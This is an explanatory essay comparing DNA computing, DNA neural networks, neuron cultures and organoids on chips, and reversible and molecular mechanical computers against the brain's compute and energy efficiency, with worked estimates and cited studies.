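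A DNA strand is a chain of four kinds of base, abbreviated A, C, G and T. A pairs with T and C pairs with G, so two strands bind firmly only if their sequences are complementary. Adleman used this pairing to solve a directed Hamiltonian path problem. Given a map of cities joined by one-way links, the task is to find a route that starts at one specified city, ends at another and visits every city exactly once. Adleman's map had only seven cities, numbered 0 to 6, so the problem could be solved by eye.

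Each city had its own random sequence of 20 bases. The strand for a link from one city to another consisted of the last 10 bases of the first city followed by the first 10 bases of the second, except that links from city 0 or to city 6 contained all 20 bases of that city. Adleman also made the complement of each city's sequence to serve as a splint. The splint for city 3, for example, paired with the end of the link 2→3 and the beginning of the link 3→4, holding them end to end. The enzyme ligase then joined them permanently.

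The experiment had five steps:

1. **Make paths.** Adleman mixed about 3 × 10^13 copies of each link strand with the splints and ligase in a tenth of a millilitre of liquid. Over four hours, the strands joined at random into paths through the map.
2. **Select the right ends.** The polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies DNA between two chosen sequences, multiplied only the paths that began at city 0 and ended at city 6.
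3. **Select the right length.** An electric field pulled the DNA through a gel, in which short molecules travel faster. Adleman cut out the band at 140 base pairs, the length of a path with seven cities.
4. **Select paths through every city.** Adleman split the double strands and added magnetic beads that carried the complement of city 1. Strands that contained city 1 stuck to the beads, and he discarded the rest. He repeated this for cities 2 to 5.
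5. **Look for survivors.** He copied whatever remained and ran it on another gel. Any DNA left at this point had to encode a valid route.

Adleman read the route by using PCR to measure how far each city's sequence lay from the start of the strand. The distances rose in steps of 20 bases, which gave the order 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6. The whole experiment took about seven days.

### Operations per second and per joule

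Adleman counted each joining of two strands as one operation and estimated about 10^14 of them in the first step. Over four hours, that is 7 × 10^9 operations per second. He thought that 10^20 operations were entirely plausible with more DNA. In the same four hours, this would give 7 × 10^15 per second, while the fastest supercomputers at the time performed about 10^12. At the concentration he used, 10^20 operations would take about 100 litres of solution.

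Joining two DNA strands uses the energy of one ATP molecule, about 5.6 × 10^-20 joules, so a joule is enough for roughly 2 × 10^19 of these operations. The energy per operation is within a factor of 20 of the Landauer limit. At the working figure of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain, DNA performs 400,000 times as many operations per joule as the brain does.

But the estimate covers only the joining of strands. PCR in step 2 also required 35 cycles between 30 and 94 °C. Even with a perfect heater, warming a tenth of a millilitre of water that many times takes about 940 joules. Including this energy reduces the result to about 10^11 operations per joule, which is less than an H100 achieves with 16-bit numbers. Using more DNA at the same concentration would not help, because the volume to heat would grow in proportion. Joining two strands is also a much less useful operation than a multiplication.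 Adleman noted that multiplying two 100-digit numbers, which is easy for an electronic computer, would be a daunting task with the available enzymes.

DNA has a more secure advantage in memory density. At Adleman's figure of one bit per cubic nanometre, 590 terabytes, the top of the estimated range for the brain's memory, would occupy about 0.005 cubic millimetres, although reading the data would be slow.

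### Why the parallelism runs out

The method needs at least one molecule for each candidate path, and the number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of cities. In 1995 the computer scientist Juris Hartmanis calculated that a 200-city version of the experiment would need DNA weighing more than the Earth.

The mass of DNA needed grows quickly with the number of cities. If each city has two outgoing links, a path through n cities involves n − 1 choices, so there are 2^(n−1) candidate paths. The table assumes one double-stranded molecule per candidate and Adleman's 20 bases per city.

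| Cities | Candidate paths | Mass of DNA |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 64 | negligible |
| 50 | 5.6 × 10^14 | 0.6 milligrams |
| 70 | 5.9 × 10^20 | 0.9 kilograms |
| 100 | 6.3 × 10^29 | 1.4 million tonnes |
| 200 | 8.0 × 10^59 | 3.5 × 10^39 kilograms |

On these assumptions, the DNA would outweigh the Earth at about 150 cities and a billion Suns at 200. Shorter codes for the cities would hardly help, because even a trillion times more DNA makes room for only 40 more cities.

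Laboratory procedures are done one after another, which limits the speed-up as Amdahl's law describes. Their number grows in proportion to the number of cities. Adleman needed a full day for five bead separations, so the 198 intermediate cities of a 200-city problem would take about 40 days at the same pace.

Each separation also loses some correct strands and keeps some wrong ones. If 95 percent of the correct strands survived each time, only about 1 in 26,000 would survive 198 separations. Errors appeared even with Adleman's seven cities. After step 3, his gel showed signs of a path that skipped city 2 and should have been too short to pass. The beads later removed it.

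Chen and Wood (2000), in *Computation with biomolecules*, recount that Richard Lipton soon adapted Adleman's approach to logic problems. In 3-SAT, an important logic problem, the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. By 2002 Adleman had solved a 20-variable case with DNA, as Miller (2002) reported in *DNA Computer Solves Complex Problem*. That case had just over a million possible assignments, which an ordinary processor could check in well under a second.

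### Better algorithms against more molecules

A better algorithm can achieve more than any practical amount of DNA. Checking every assignment of n variables in 3-SAT takes 2^n trials, so 10^20 molecules can cover about 66 variables. Before October 2026, the best known algorithm for 3-SAT took about 1.307^n steps, apart from factors that grow more slowly. With 10^20 steps, it could handle about 172 variables. For 100 variables, it needs about 4 × 10^11 steps, compared with about 10^30 for an exhaustive search.

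Most computer scientists expected any further improvement to leave the running time exponential. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, says that there is some constant ε > 0 for which no algorithm can solve every 3-SAT problem in 2^(εn) steps. In October 2026 AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of the new algorithms as

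2^(c × n × log log n ÷ √log n),

where c is a constant. The fraction log log n ÷ √log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the time eventually falls below 2^(εn) for every ε. 3-SAT therefore does not need exponential time, and for large enough problems the new algorithms beat an exhaustive search by any fixed quantity of DNA.

However, "large enough" is far beyond any real problem. With logarithms to base 2, the fraction is still 0.97 for a million variables and 0.66 for 2^100. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculated the problem size at which Anthropic's method overtakes the best earlier ones. Even after improvements, and with only as many conditions as variables, that size is about 2^420 conditions, while the observable universe contains roughly 2^266 atoms. Faster methods may exist, but Brunner and colleagues consider it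 plausible that none can reduce the exponent from n to a smaller power such as n^0.99.

The result also applies to guess-and-check computation in general, which Adleman's tube carried out physically. In *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, Strassle (2026) shows that an ordinary computer can reproduce t steps of an idealised guess-and-check machine in time slightly less than exponential in t. This does not clearly speed up Adleman's own problem, because recording the order of n cities takes about n log n bits, and the extra factor of log n outweighs the saving. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) describes the same obstacle for several network problems whose solutions must be connected.

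### Neural networks made of DNA

The exponential demand for DNA discouraged work on brute-force search, and researchers turned to circuits that process a given input, according to *Nano scale instance-based learning using non-specific hybridization of DNA sequences*. Most of these circuits use strand displacement, a reaction that needs no enzymes:

1. An output strand pairs with part of a longer strand, and a few bases of the longer strand, called the toehold, stay exposed.
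2. An input strand with a matching sequence binds to the toehold.
3. The input then pairs with the rest of the longer strand base by base, and pushes the output strand off.
4. The freed output strand can act as the input to another reaction.

The new pairing is more stable than the old one, so each reaction lowers the system's free energy. Designers can combine these reactions to build an AND gate, which releases its output only when two inputs are present. *Accelerating DNA computing via freeze-thaw cycling* notes that researchers have used circuits built from these reactions to compute the square roots of four-bit numbers.

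In a DNA neural network, concentrations usually represent numbers. An input strand converts other molecules into a product, and the amount of those molecules available acts as the weight. Products from different inputs add up because they mix in the same liquid. The totals for different categories then compete until one wins and produces a fluorescent signal. *Lipid vesicle-based molecular robots* traces these networks from one with four neurons to one that sorts 144-bit patterns into 32 categories.

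Earlier DNA neural networks used weights that an electronic computer had calculated. Cherry and Qian (2025), in *Supervised learning in DNA neural networks*, built one that learns its weights from molecular examples. Each training example contains strands for the dark pixels of a handwritten digit on a 10-by-10 grid and a label that identifies the digit. The pixels and label together release activator strands, which switch on the connections between those pixels and that digit. More examples raise the activator concentrations, and the network later uses these concentrations as weights to classify new images.

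The network uses more than a thousand types of strand, according to Caltech's *DNA-based neural network learns from examples to solve problems*. *A profile in courage*, a blog post about the research, reports an accuracy of 53 to 81 percent, depending on the digit. The memory lasts several days, or months if frozen. Cherry and Qian could train the same set of molecules on different patterns, but each tube worked only once because classification used up the strands. The project took seven years, and the researchers abandoned their first design after three because each repair caused a new fault elsewhere.

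*Heat-rechargeable computation in DNA logic circuits and neural networks* (Song and Qian, 2025) describes DNA circuits that can be used more than once. Their strands are designed to fold on themselves as a hot solution cools. The folds store energy by keeping the strands out of their most stable pairing. An input strand acts as a catalyst that releases this energy. Afterwards, a pulse of heat separates the strands, and they fold back into the energy-storing state as they cool.

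The method worked for both a logic circuit and a neural network. Lara Translate's *DNA circuits store data* reports a system of more than 200 different molecules that completed at least 16 cycles. The method was still slow. ECOticias' *They perform calculations using DNA that recharges with heat* reports that amplifying a signal roughly tenfold took hours. Used input strands also remain in the solution, and the operator has to neutralise them before the next round.

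### DNA compared with a brain

Huang and Noh (2025) report in *DNA Circuits That Learn* that current DNA neural networks take minutes to hours to run. To choose between two digits, a network with 100 inputs needs about 200 multiply-accumulates, or 400 operations. If that takes an hour, its throughput is about 0.1 operations per second. The billions of molecules in a droplet do not raise this figure, because they do not perform separate calculations. Their concentrations together represent a few hundred numbers.

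Matching 10^15 FLOP/s would take about 10^16 such droplets, which would fill 10 million cubic metres at one microlitre each. At an hour per stage, a DNA network would also need four days for the hundred or so sequential steps that a brain completes in a second.

The chemistry itself could be nearly as efficient as a brain. A droplet with a few billion strands of a thousand types has a few million copies of each. If each copy releases about as much energy as one of Adleman's joinings, the network would perform roughly 10^13 operations per joule, compared with 5 × 10^13 for the brain. Resetting the network with heat would eliminate that efficiency. Warming one microlitre of water from 25 to 95 °C takes about 0.3 joules, which would reduce the figure to 1,400 operations per joule unless the apparatus could recover most of the heat.

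Building a much larger network in one tube is harder still, because a well-mixed liquid has no wires. Each connection needs its own sequence, and a strand reacts with its partner only if the two collide by chance. If one litre held a million copies of a different strand for each of 10^14 synapses, the DNA would weigh only a few grams, but each partner would be so rare that a strand would take about 19,000 years on average to meet one, even at the rate of a fast displacement reaction. Unintended reactions also increase with the number of strand types. Huang and Noh suggest dividing the liquid into small compartments, which would bring partners together sooner, but a large network would then need a way to carry signals between compartments.

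DNA networks make more sense where the input is already molecular. Huang and Noh propose circuits that learn to recognise patterns of disease markers in a patient's sample and could eventually control the release of a drug. Speed matters less there, and the circuit would need no electronic sensor to convert the chemistry into numbers. *A profile in courage* questions even this use, because living cells mostly signal by means other than short single strands of DNA.

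## Living neurons grown on chips

Unlike DNA in a tube, neurons grow their own wiring. They already perform brain-scale computation in the brain, so some researchers compute with living neurons instead of imitating them. They take cells from mouse embryos or grow them from stem cells, keep them alive on a silicon chip, and connect them to a computer. The computing power of such a culture depends on how large it can grow and how precisely researchers can train it.

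### Writing signals and reading them

The chip carries a multielectrode array, a grid of tiny metal contacts beneath the cells. When a neuron fires, a nearby contact picks up a small change in voltage, and software records a spike if the change is well above the background noise. The software sends a signal in by applying a brief voltage pulse to a contact, which can make nearby neurons fire. The pulse also reaches the recording contacts, where it can look like a spike, so the software has to ignore their readings during each pulse.

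Some cultures are flat layers of cells. Others are organoids, small balls of tissue that grow from stem cells and contain several of the cell types found in a developing brain.

Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, connected flat cultures to a simplified version of the video game Pong. Each culture in their system, DishBrain, had 800,000 to 1 million mouse or human cells on an array of about 26,000 contacts. The software could read 1,024 contacts at once but used only eight for input. The game ran in a loop:

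1. One of the eight input contacts pulsed. Its position showed where the ball was relative to the paddle, and the pulses sped up from 4 to 40 per second as the ball approached.
2. Every 10 milliseconds, the software counted spikes in two sets of "motor" regions. More activity in one set moved the paddle up, and more in the other moved it down.
3. After a hit, all eight contacts pulsed together for a tenth of a second.
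4. After a miss, the contacts pulsed at random for four seconds. The game then paused for four seconds before the next serve.

Neurons in a dish have no motive to win a game, so Kagan and colleagues relied on the free energy principle, a theory that living systems change in ways that make their input more predictable. If the theory is right, random pulses after a miss should push a culture away from the firing patterns that led to it. Learning here means that rallies get longer during a session, but not in control sessions.

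### Pong and pole balancing

Kagan and colleagues compared the first 5 minutes of 20-minute sessions with the last 15. Their controls were chips with no cells, cultures that moved the paddle without receiving signals, and a simulated paddle driven by random noise. Only the cultures that played with feedback improved. The t-statistic for the improvement was 10.4 over 138 sessions with human cells and 6.2 over 101 sessions with mouse cells. Dividing each by the square root of its number of sessions gives effects of roughly 0.9 and 0.6 standard deviations.

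In another 486 sessions, the researchers either replaced the random pulses with a pause in stimulation or let the ball keep bouncing after a miss. Rallies grew significantly longer over a session only when the neurons received the random pulses.

These effects are large, but the sessions were not independent tests because they came from just 11 human and 9 mouse cultures. The human cells also began worse than the controls, so part of their gain was recovery from a poor start. The skill was modest, since a run of more than three hits counted as a long rally. The cultures also did not reliably retain what they had learned between sessions.

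Improving at a game is not sufficient evidence that neurons have learned. In *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids*, Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues cite an experiment in which a hydrogel, a water-filled polymer with no cells, also improved at Pong. They gave mouse organoids a harder task, keeping a simulated pole upright on a moving cart. Two neurons received signals about the pole's angle, and the firing of two others pushed the cart left or right. When recent performance fell below the longer-term average, the software stimulated other neurons in the organoid between attempts.

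The team ran 38 experiments on 16 organoids, in 15-minute cycles separated by 45 minutes of rest. A cycle counted as proficient if it passed a threshold based on the best 1 percent of results from a controller that acted randomly.

| Training | Cycles | Proficient |
|---|---|---|
| No stimulation | 131 | 2.3% |
| Randomly chosen neurons | 68 | 4.4% |
| Neurons chosen by a learning program | 92 | 22.8% |

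UC Santa Cruz's *Brain organoids can be trained to solve a goal-directed task* (2026) gives the better-known comparison of 46 percent with 4.5 percent. The University of California's *Organoid Training System and Methods* shows that the 46 percent comes from separate experiments that used only the learning program instead of alternating between methods, so the fairer comparison is 23 percent with 4 percent.

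The best evidence that the organoids themselves changed comes from a drug test. According to AZoLifeSciences' *Lab-Grown Brain Tissue Masters a Classic Computing Benchmark* (2026), the learning disappeared when the team added NBQX and APV, two drugs that block signals at excitatory synapses, which a hydrogel doesn't have. But performance returned to its starting level after 45 minutes of rest.

### How much the software contributes

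The learning program in the pole experiment recorded which stimulations were followed by better balancing and used that record to select the next ones, so the program and the organoid learned together. The researchers had also mapped each organoid's connections beforehand to find input and output neurons with strong links, and they chose different neurons if the pole never stayed up for 10 seconds in the first cycle. An ordinary program can balance a simulated pole using four fixed weights, so the task needs very little computation.

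In reservoir computing, it is even harder to separate the tissue's contribution from the software's. A complicated physical system, the reservoir, turns each input into a rich pattern of activity, and a simple program, the readout, learns to sort the patterns. In 2023, Cai and colleagues built such a system, Brainoware, with a human brain organoid as the reservoir. They converted recordings of eight people speaking vowels into electrical pulses and trained the readout to identify the speaker from the organoid's response.

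*Advanced Brain‐on‐a‐Chip for Wetware Computing*, a review, lists Brainoware's accuracy at identifying speakers as 78 ± 5 percent, with logistic regression as the readout. Brainoware also scored 0.82 at predicting a chaotic equation, with linear regression. *Real-time sensing-integrated organoid-on-a-chip platforms* reports that speech accuracy was about 51 percent before the organoid was trained. Guessing among eight speakers would give 12.5 percent, so most of the performance above chance was present before training.

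Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2025) say in *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* that gains in experiments of this kind typically come from a better readout, whether or not the synapses change. Brainoware's connections did change during training, so the organoid may have contributed some of the gain. The test Ma and colleagues proposed for optical processors would help here too. Researchers would remove the organoid and find the smallest digital network that does as well in its place.

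### The case for organoid intelligence

Supporters of this research argue that today's small results matter less than the kind of learning involved. In 2023 Lena Smirnova, Thomas Hartung and colleagues set out a programme called organoid intelligence. It would enlarge organoids from about 50,000 cells to 10 million, supply them with fluid through fine channels, surround them with electrodes and train them with help from machine learning. *First Organoid Intelligence (OI) workshop to form an OI community* bases the case for this work on the brain's ability to learn continually, pick signals out of noise and run on 20 watts. Organoids might inherit some of these abilities without anyone having to understand them first. The programme also has medical aims, such as studying how Alzheimer's disease affects learning, and these don't require organoids to outperform a chip.

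Some evidence suggests that cultures learn from few examples. Khajehnejad and colleagues, most of them at Cortical Labs, the Melbourne company behind DishBrain, compared its cultures with three standard reinforcement-learning programs. Each program got 70 rallies, about as many as a culture plays in 20 minutes. The cultures averaged more hits per rally than the programs, even those that received only the positions of the ball and paddle.

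After tens of thousands of rallies, all three programs overtook the cultures. A program can play simulated rallies much faster than real time, so the cultures' advantage would matter mainly where each example is slow or expensive to obtain. The comparison also followed pilot studies in which an algorithm searched for the arrangement of motor regions that gave the best play.

### What the commercial machines offer

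Cortical Labs now sells a self-contained unit called the CL1. Tom's Hardware's *Human brain cells set to power two new data centers* reports that it contains 200,000 human neurons, which live for up to six months, and costs about $35,000. HotHardware's *Cortical Labs Ships $35K Bio-Computer With Human Brain Cells For AI Research* had earlier reported 800,000 neurons, 59 input channels and a price of $20,000 per unit in a rack of 30. The company has shown a CL1 playing the video game Doom.

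Cortical Labs' chief executive, Hon Weng Chong, has said that the system uses less energy than a handheld calculator, according to TechSpot's *That Doom-running, human brain cell-powered computer is headed for data centers*. This can be true only of the cells. At the brain's average of 20 watts for 86 billion neurons, 200,000 neurons use about 47 millionths of a watt. Stan (2026) reports Cortical Labs' figure of about 25 watts for the whole unit in *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating*. That is more than a human brain uses and over 500,000 times what the neurons use, with the rest running the electronics and life support.

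If a brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s and each cell in a CL1 did as much work as an average brain neuron, the CL1 would perform 2.3 × 10^9 operations per second. At 25 watts, that is 9 × 10^7 operations per joule, about 1/15,000 of an H100's peak. A larger system could share its life support among many more cells, as a body does. A resting person uses about 100 watts in total, only five times what the brain uses.

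In August 2026 the National University of Singapore's medical school, the data centre operator DayOne and Cortical Labs presented a rack of 20 CL1s. NUS Medicine (2026) describes it as a way to expand AI capacity with much less power, but Stan points out that the announcement contained no energy figures. In the same announcement, Chong makes the narrower claim that the cells can supplement AI where data is scarce, for example in drug discovery or fraud detection. The partners hope to expand the site to as many as 1,000 units, and Cortical Labs plans another 120 in Melbourne.

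The Swiss company FinalSpark rents out access to organoids instead. *Open and remotely accessible Neuroplatform for research in wetware computing* (Jordan, Kutter and colleagues, 2024) describes a laboratory where researchers can stimulate organoids and record from them over the internet at any hour. In 2024 academic users paid about $500 a month. According to *Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids*, the platform holds 16 organoids, each about half a millimetre wide with eight electrodes, and they can stay active for up to about 100 days. At the brain's average density, each would contain about 4,000 neurons, though young tissue can be denser. A constant flow of fluid keeps them alive, so here too the pumps, temperature control and recording equipment must use far more power than the neurons.

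### What stops a culture from growing into a brain

| System | Neurons | Number needed to match a brain's 86 billion |
|---|---|---|
| One FinalSpark organoid | about 4,000 | 21 million |
| One CL1 | 200,000 | 430,000 |
| One DishBrain culture | up to 1 million cells | 86,000 |
| Organoid in the 2023 programme's plan | up to 10 million cells | 8,600 |
| Planned Singapore site, 1,000 CL1s | 200 million | 430 |

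Matching the brain's number of neurons with CL1s would take 430,000 units, which would draw 11 megawatts and cost $8.6 billion at the lower price. They would still be 430,000 separate dishes. A larger piece of tissue would be better, but oxygen limits its size. Without blood vessels, oxygen has to diffuse in from the surface while the cells along the way consume it. In a ball of tissue, it just reaches the centre when the radius is

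R = √(6 × D × C ÷ M).

D measures how fast oxygen diffuses through tissue, about 2 × 10^-9 square metres per second. C is the oxygen concentration at the tissue's surface, about 0.2 moles per cubic metre in fluid saturated with air. M is the rate at which the tissue uses oxygen. A 1.5-litre brain that burns glucose at 20 watts uses about 0.03 moles per cubic metre per second, which gives a maximum radius of 0.3 millimetres. FinalSpark's organoids are just under this limit. Immature cells use less oxygen, so some organoids grow to several millimetres, but their centres often die.

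A brain avoids the problem with capillaries, which run within a few hundredths of a millimetre of nearly every neuron. *Brain organoids and organoid intelligence* describes systems of tiny fluid channels that researchers are developing as a substitute. Physics allows a solution, since brains have one, but an engineer who copied it would have to grow something close to a whole organ.

Electrodes are a second bottleneck. DishBrain had one recording channel for every thousand cells and one input for about every 100,000. A CL1 has 59 inputs, one for every 3,400 neurons. *Real-time sensing-integrated organoid-on-a-chip platforms* notes that a flat, rigid chip reaches only the neurons on an organoid's surface. Larger organoids would have a smaller share of their cells within reach. Cultures linked through electrodes would also exchange far less information than neighbouring brain regions do.

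Even a well-trained culture would be a poor product, because nobody can copy it. An engineer can load the weights of an artificial network onto a million chips, which spreads the cost of training over all of them. A culture stores what it has learned in synapses that no instrument can read out in full or set to chosen values, and every culture wires itself differently. Each one would need its own training, which would be lost when the cells died within months, and so far the effects of training have faded much sooner than that.

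Cultured neurons also work no faster than those in a brain, so living tissue would have to be larger or better organised to exceed one. Bostrom's limit for signal delay would allow about 75 times the brain's volume, but the largest cultures are tens of thousands of times smaller than a brain.

Ethics could limit the size of neuron cultures before biology does. Kagan and colleagues called their cultures sentient, but only in the sense of being "responsive to sensory impressions", which does not imply that they feel anything. *What Is It like to Be a Brain Organoid?* discusses whether organoids could have conscious experience, and cites work in which they produced electrical activity similar to that recorded from a human scalp. There is no agreed test for whether such tissue can suffer. David Haussler, who helped lead the pole-balancing research, told UC Santa Cruz that replacing computers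 with lab-grown brain tissue would raise serious ethical issues, especially with human cells. The concern grows as cultures become more like brains, so rules to protect them would probably be strictest for cultures large enough that they might compete with a brain.

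## Reversible logic and molecular mechanical computers

Neurons and conventional chips both erase information as they work, so the Landauer limit applies to them. A reversible computer avoids most of this erasure, and in principle it could exceed the ceiling that Ho and colleagues calculated for conventional silicon. Engineers have built simple reversible circuits in silicon. The best-known non-silicon designs have moving parts the size of molecules, and nobody has built any of them.

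### Computing without erasing

Landauer thought useful computers had to erase information. A machine could save every intermediate result, but its memory would fill up, and it would have to erase that memory before the next job. Charles Bennett of IBM showed how to avoid this in *Logical Reversibility of Computation* (1973). The machine computes while recording every step, copies the answer, and then runs the computation backwards, which clears the record without erasing information.

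| After this stage | Working memory | History | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Input | Blank | Blank |
| Compute | Answer | Record of every step | Blank |
| Copy | Answer | Record of every step | Answer |
| Uncompute | Input | Blank | Answer |

The last stage works because each entry in the history follows from what the machine did, so running the machine backwards removes the entries one by one without erasing anything. Copying the answer into blank memory doesn't require erasure either. In his slides, Bennett compares the method to laying a row of stepping stones across a river and then picking them up again.

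The method takes about twice as many steps as ordinary computing and stores one history record per step. Bennett showed how to use less memory by taking more steps. Suppose a job takes a million steps and uses 100 cells of working memory. The machine can divide it into 100 segments of 10,000 steps, uncompute each segment before starting the next, and keep only a 100-cell snapshot from each. It then needs 10,000 history records and 10,000 cells for snapshots, instead of a million records. For n steps and s cells, the total of records and snapshot cells is 2√(ns), but the machine performs every step four times, twice forwards and twice backwards.

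*Time, Space, and Energy in Reversible Computing* points out that even a reversible machine must eventually erase old records to make room if its memory is limited. But the minimum energy for this depends on how much information the machine erases, and a long calculation with a short answer may require erasing very little.

Reversible circuits also need different gates, because the output of an AND gate does not always determine its inputs. The Fredkin gate has three inputs (A, B and C) and three outputs. It passes A through unchanged and swaps B and C if A is 1.

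| A in | B in | C in | A out | B out | C out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every row has a different output, so the output determines the input, and a second Fredkin gate restores it. If C starts at 0, C out is A AND B. If B starts at 0 and C at 1, C out is NOT A. These two functions are enough to build any logic circuit. But each AND needs an extra 0 as input and leaves two extra outputs, which the circuit must store until it can uncompute them.

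Neural networks suit this scheme well. Adding a product to a running sum of whole numbers is already reversible, because subtracting the product restores the old sum. A circuit can therefore multiply two numbers, add the product to the sum and uncompute the multiplication. After 16,384 multiply-accumulates, only the sum is left to erase. If the sum has 32 bits, the circuit erases about 0.002 bits per multiply-accumulate.

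### Adiabatic charging

Avoiding erasure saves little energy unless the hardware also stops wasting the energy that carries each signal. A conventional chip charges a wire by connecting it abruptly to the full supply voltage V. For a wire of capacitance C, the supply delivers CV² of energy. Half becomes heat in the transistor as the wire charges, and the other half is stored in the wire and becomes heat when it discharges.

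In adiabatic charging, the supply voltage rises gradually and the wire's voltage follows closely behind. If this takes a time t, the current is CV/t, and the heat released in a resistance R is

E = (CV/t)² × R × t = CV² × (RC/t).

Taking twice as long to charge the wire halves the heat. If the charging time t is 100 times RC, the loss is 1 percent of CV², compared with 50 percent in a conventional chip. When the supply voltage falls again, most of the stored energy flows back into the supply for reuse.

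The circuit can recover this energy only if it still has information about whether the wire holds a 0 or a 1, because it must connect the wire to a supply at the matching voltage. *RENESIS* (2026), which describes software for designing such circuits, explains that discarding a bit in an adiabatic chip therefore wastes roughly the full energy of a switch, far more than the Landauer limit. Adiabatic charging needs reversible logic to avoid this loss.

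Leakage limits how far slowing down can help, because a transistor leaks for as long as the step lasts. The total loss in a step of duration t is a/t + bt, where a and b depend on the technology. It is lowest at t = √(a/b), where it equals 2√(ab). *Quantum Foundations of Classical Reversible Computing* (2021) concludes that raising the maximum efficiency 100-fold requires a 10,000-fold improvement in the ratio of leakage time to charging time. The circuit would also run 100 times slower.

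The power supply can cancel the gain as well. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) notes that about as much power flows into a reversible chip as into a conventional one. The reversible chip saves energy by returning it to the supply. If the supply lost a tenth of the energy in every cycle, the chip could cut energy use by at most a factor of ten.

### Why reversible machines should be slow and parallel

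Suppose a machine has N devices that each perform f operations per second, and each operation loses an energy cf, in proportion to the speed. The total power is

P = N × f × cf = cNf².

At a fixed power, each device can therefore run at f = √(P/cN), and the throughput of the whole machine is

N × f = √(NP/c).

At a fixed total power P, a reversible machine with 100 times as many devices must run each one at a tenth of the speed, but together they perform ten times as many operations per second. In a conventional machine, each operation uses a fixed energy e, so throughput cannot exceed P/e however many devices share the power.

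The same rule can save power instead of adding throughput. Hannah Earley, a co-founder of the British company Vaire Computing, told FirstPrinciples that running a chip at half speed cuts its energy use to a quarter. Twice as many chips can then do the same work using half the power.

Before Vaire, Earley worked out in *Engines of Parsimony* (2020) how this makes a computer's throughput depend on its size. The devices fill its volume V, but heat has to leave through its surface area A. Replacing N with V and P with A gives a throughput proportional to √(AV), while an irreversible machine's grows only with A. Making a machine ten times larger in every dimension would therefore multiply its throughput by about 316 if it were reversible and by 100 if it were not. Earley proved that no computer above absolute zero can scale better than √(AV), which strengthened an earlier result by the engineer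 Michael Frank.

That analysis did not include communication between the devices. Earley's thesis, *On the performance and programming of reversible molecular computers* (2021), finds that communication reduces the advantage, though reversible machines can still scale better than irreversible ones.

The advantage is also in throughput, not latency. In the example with 100 times as many devices, each step takes ten times as long, so any serial part of the job runs ten times slower, and the extra devices can't speed it up (Amdahl's law). This could still be fast enough for a machine that imitated a brain at the brain's own pace. If each 10-millisecond stage of processing took 1,000 sequential gate operations, a 100-kilohertz clock would be enough. A mind that ran thousands of times faster than a brain would need much faster gates and would lose much of the energy saving.

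### Rod logic

K. Eric Drexler developed the best-known design for a molecular mechanical computer in his 1991 MIT thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation*, and his 1992 book *Nanosystems*. The design uses sliding rods about a nanometre wide, with knobs along their sides. Freitas describes how it works in *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (1999).

Two rods cross at right angles inside a rigid housing, and the first represents a bit by sitting in one of two positions. In one of them, a knob on the first rod blocks the second. A clock then pulls on the second rod, and the output is whether that rod moves. If two input rods can each block the same output rod, it moves only when both are out of the way, which makes a logic gate. A small force on an input rod can hold back a larger force on the output rod, so signals do not fade as they pass from gate to gate.

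To avoid erasing bits, the machine moves its rods one after another until they reach an answer, copies the answer into a register, and then slides the rods back in reverse order. This is a mechanical version of Bennett's method. According to Freitas, a conventional design erases 0.1 to 1 bits per gate in each cycle, while one that retracts its rods might erase less than 0.0001 bits.

Drexler's benchmark processor has a million gates in a cube about 400 nanometres wide. It would run at a gigahertz and perform about 10^9 operations per second on 60 nanowatts, or 1.7 × 10^16 operations per joule. That is more than 300 times the brain's efficiency if the brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s. Each gate would lose 1.3 × 10^-23 joules per cycle, about 1/220 of the Landauer limit.

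A million of these processors would match the brain's 10^15 operations per second in a cube 40 micrometres wide, using 60 milliwatts. The memory would take up much more space. At Freitas's figure of 10^7 bits per cubic micrometre for mechanical registers, the 59 to 590 terabytes estimated for the brain would fill 0.05 to 0.5 cubic millimetres.

Larger machines would have to slow down. At the benchmark's power density of about 10^12 watts per cubic metre, processors that filled the volume of a brain would release more than a billion watts. Running them slower would reduce the energy each operation loses to friction, but not the heat from each register reset. The gates account for only 13 of the benchmark's 60 nanowatts. The benchmark also has 10,000 registers, and resetting one releases about kT ln 2 of heat. If all of them reset in every cycle, they would use another 29 nanowatts.

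Freitas accepts that electronics could switch 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than mechanical computers, because electrons are much lighter than atoms. Mechanical signals cannot exceed the speed of sound, which is about 10,000 metres per second in diamond. That is still about 80 times faster than signals in the fastest nerve fibres.

### Links and joints

Sliding parts cause friction, so Merkle, Freitas and colleagues (2018), in *Mechanical Computing Systems Using Only Links and Rotary Joints*, replaced them with stiff bars and hinges. They combine these into two mechanisms:

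- **A lock** consists of two hinged parallelograms joined by a bar. Either one can lean over to represent a 1. When it does, the bar changes angle and jams the other parallelogram in place.
- **A balance** is a bar with a hinge at each end and one in the middle. The clock pushes the middle. If a lock holds one end still, the other end moves.

The state of the locks determines where each push goes, and the resulting movement sets the next lock. Merkle and colleagues showed that these two mechanisms can form every standard logic gate, a memory and a Fredkin gate. Running the clock backwards reverses the computation.

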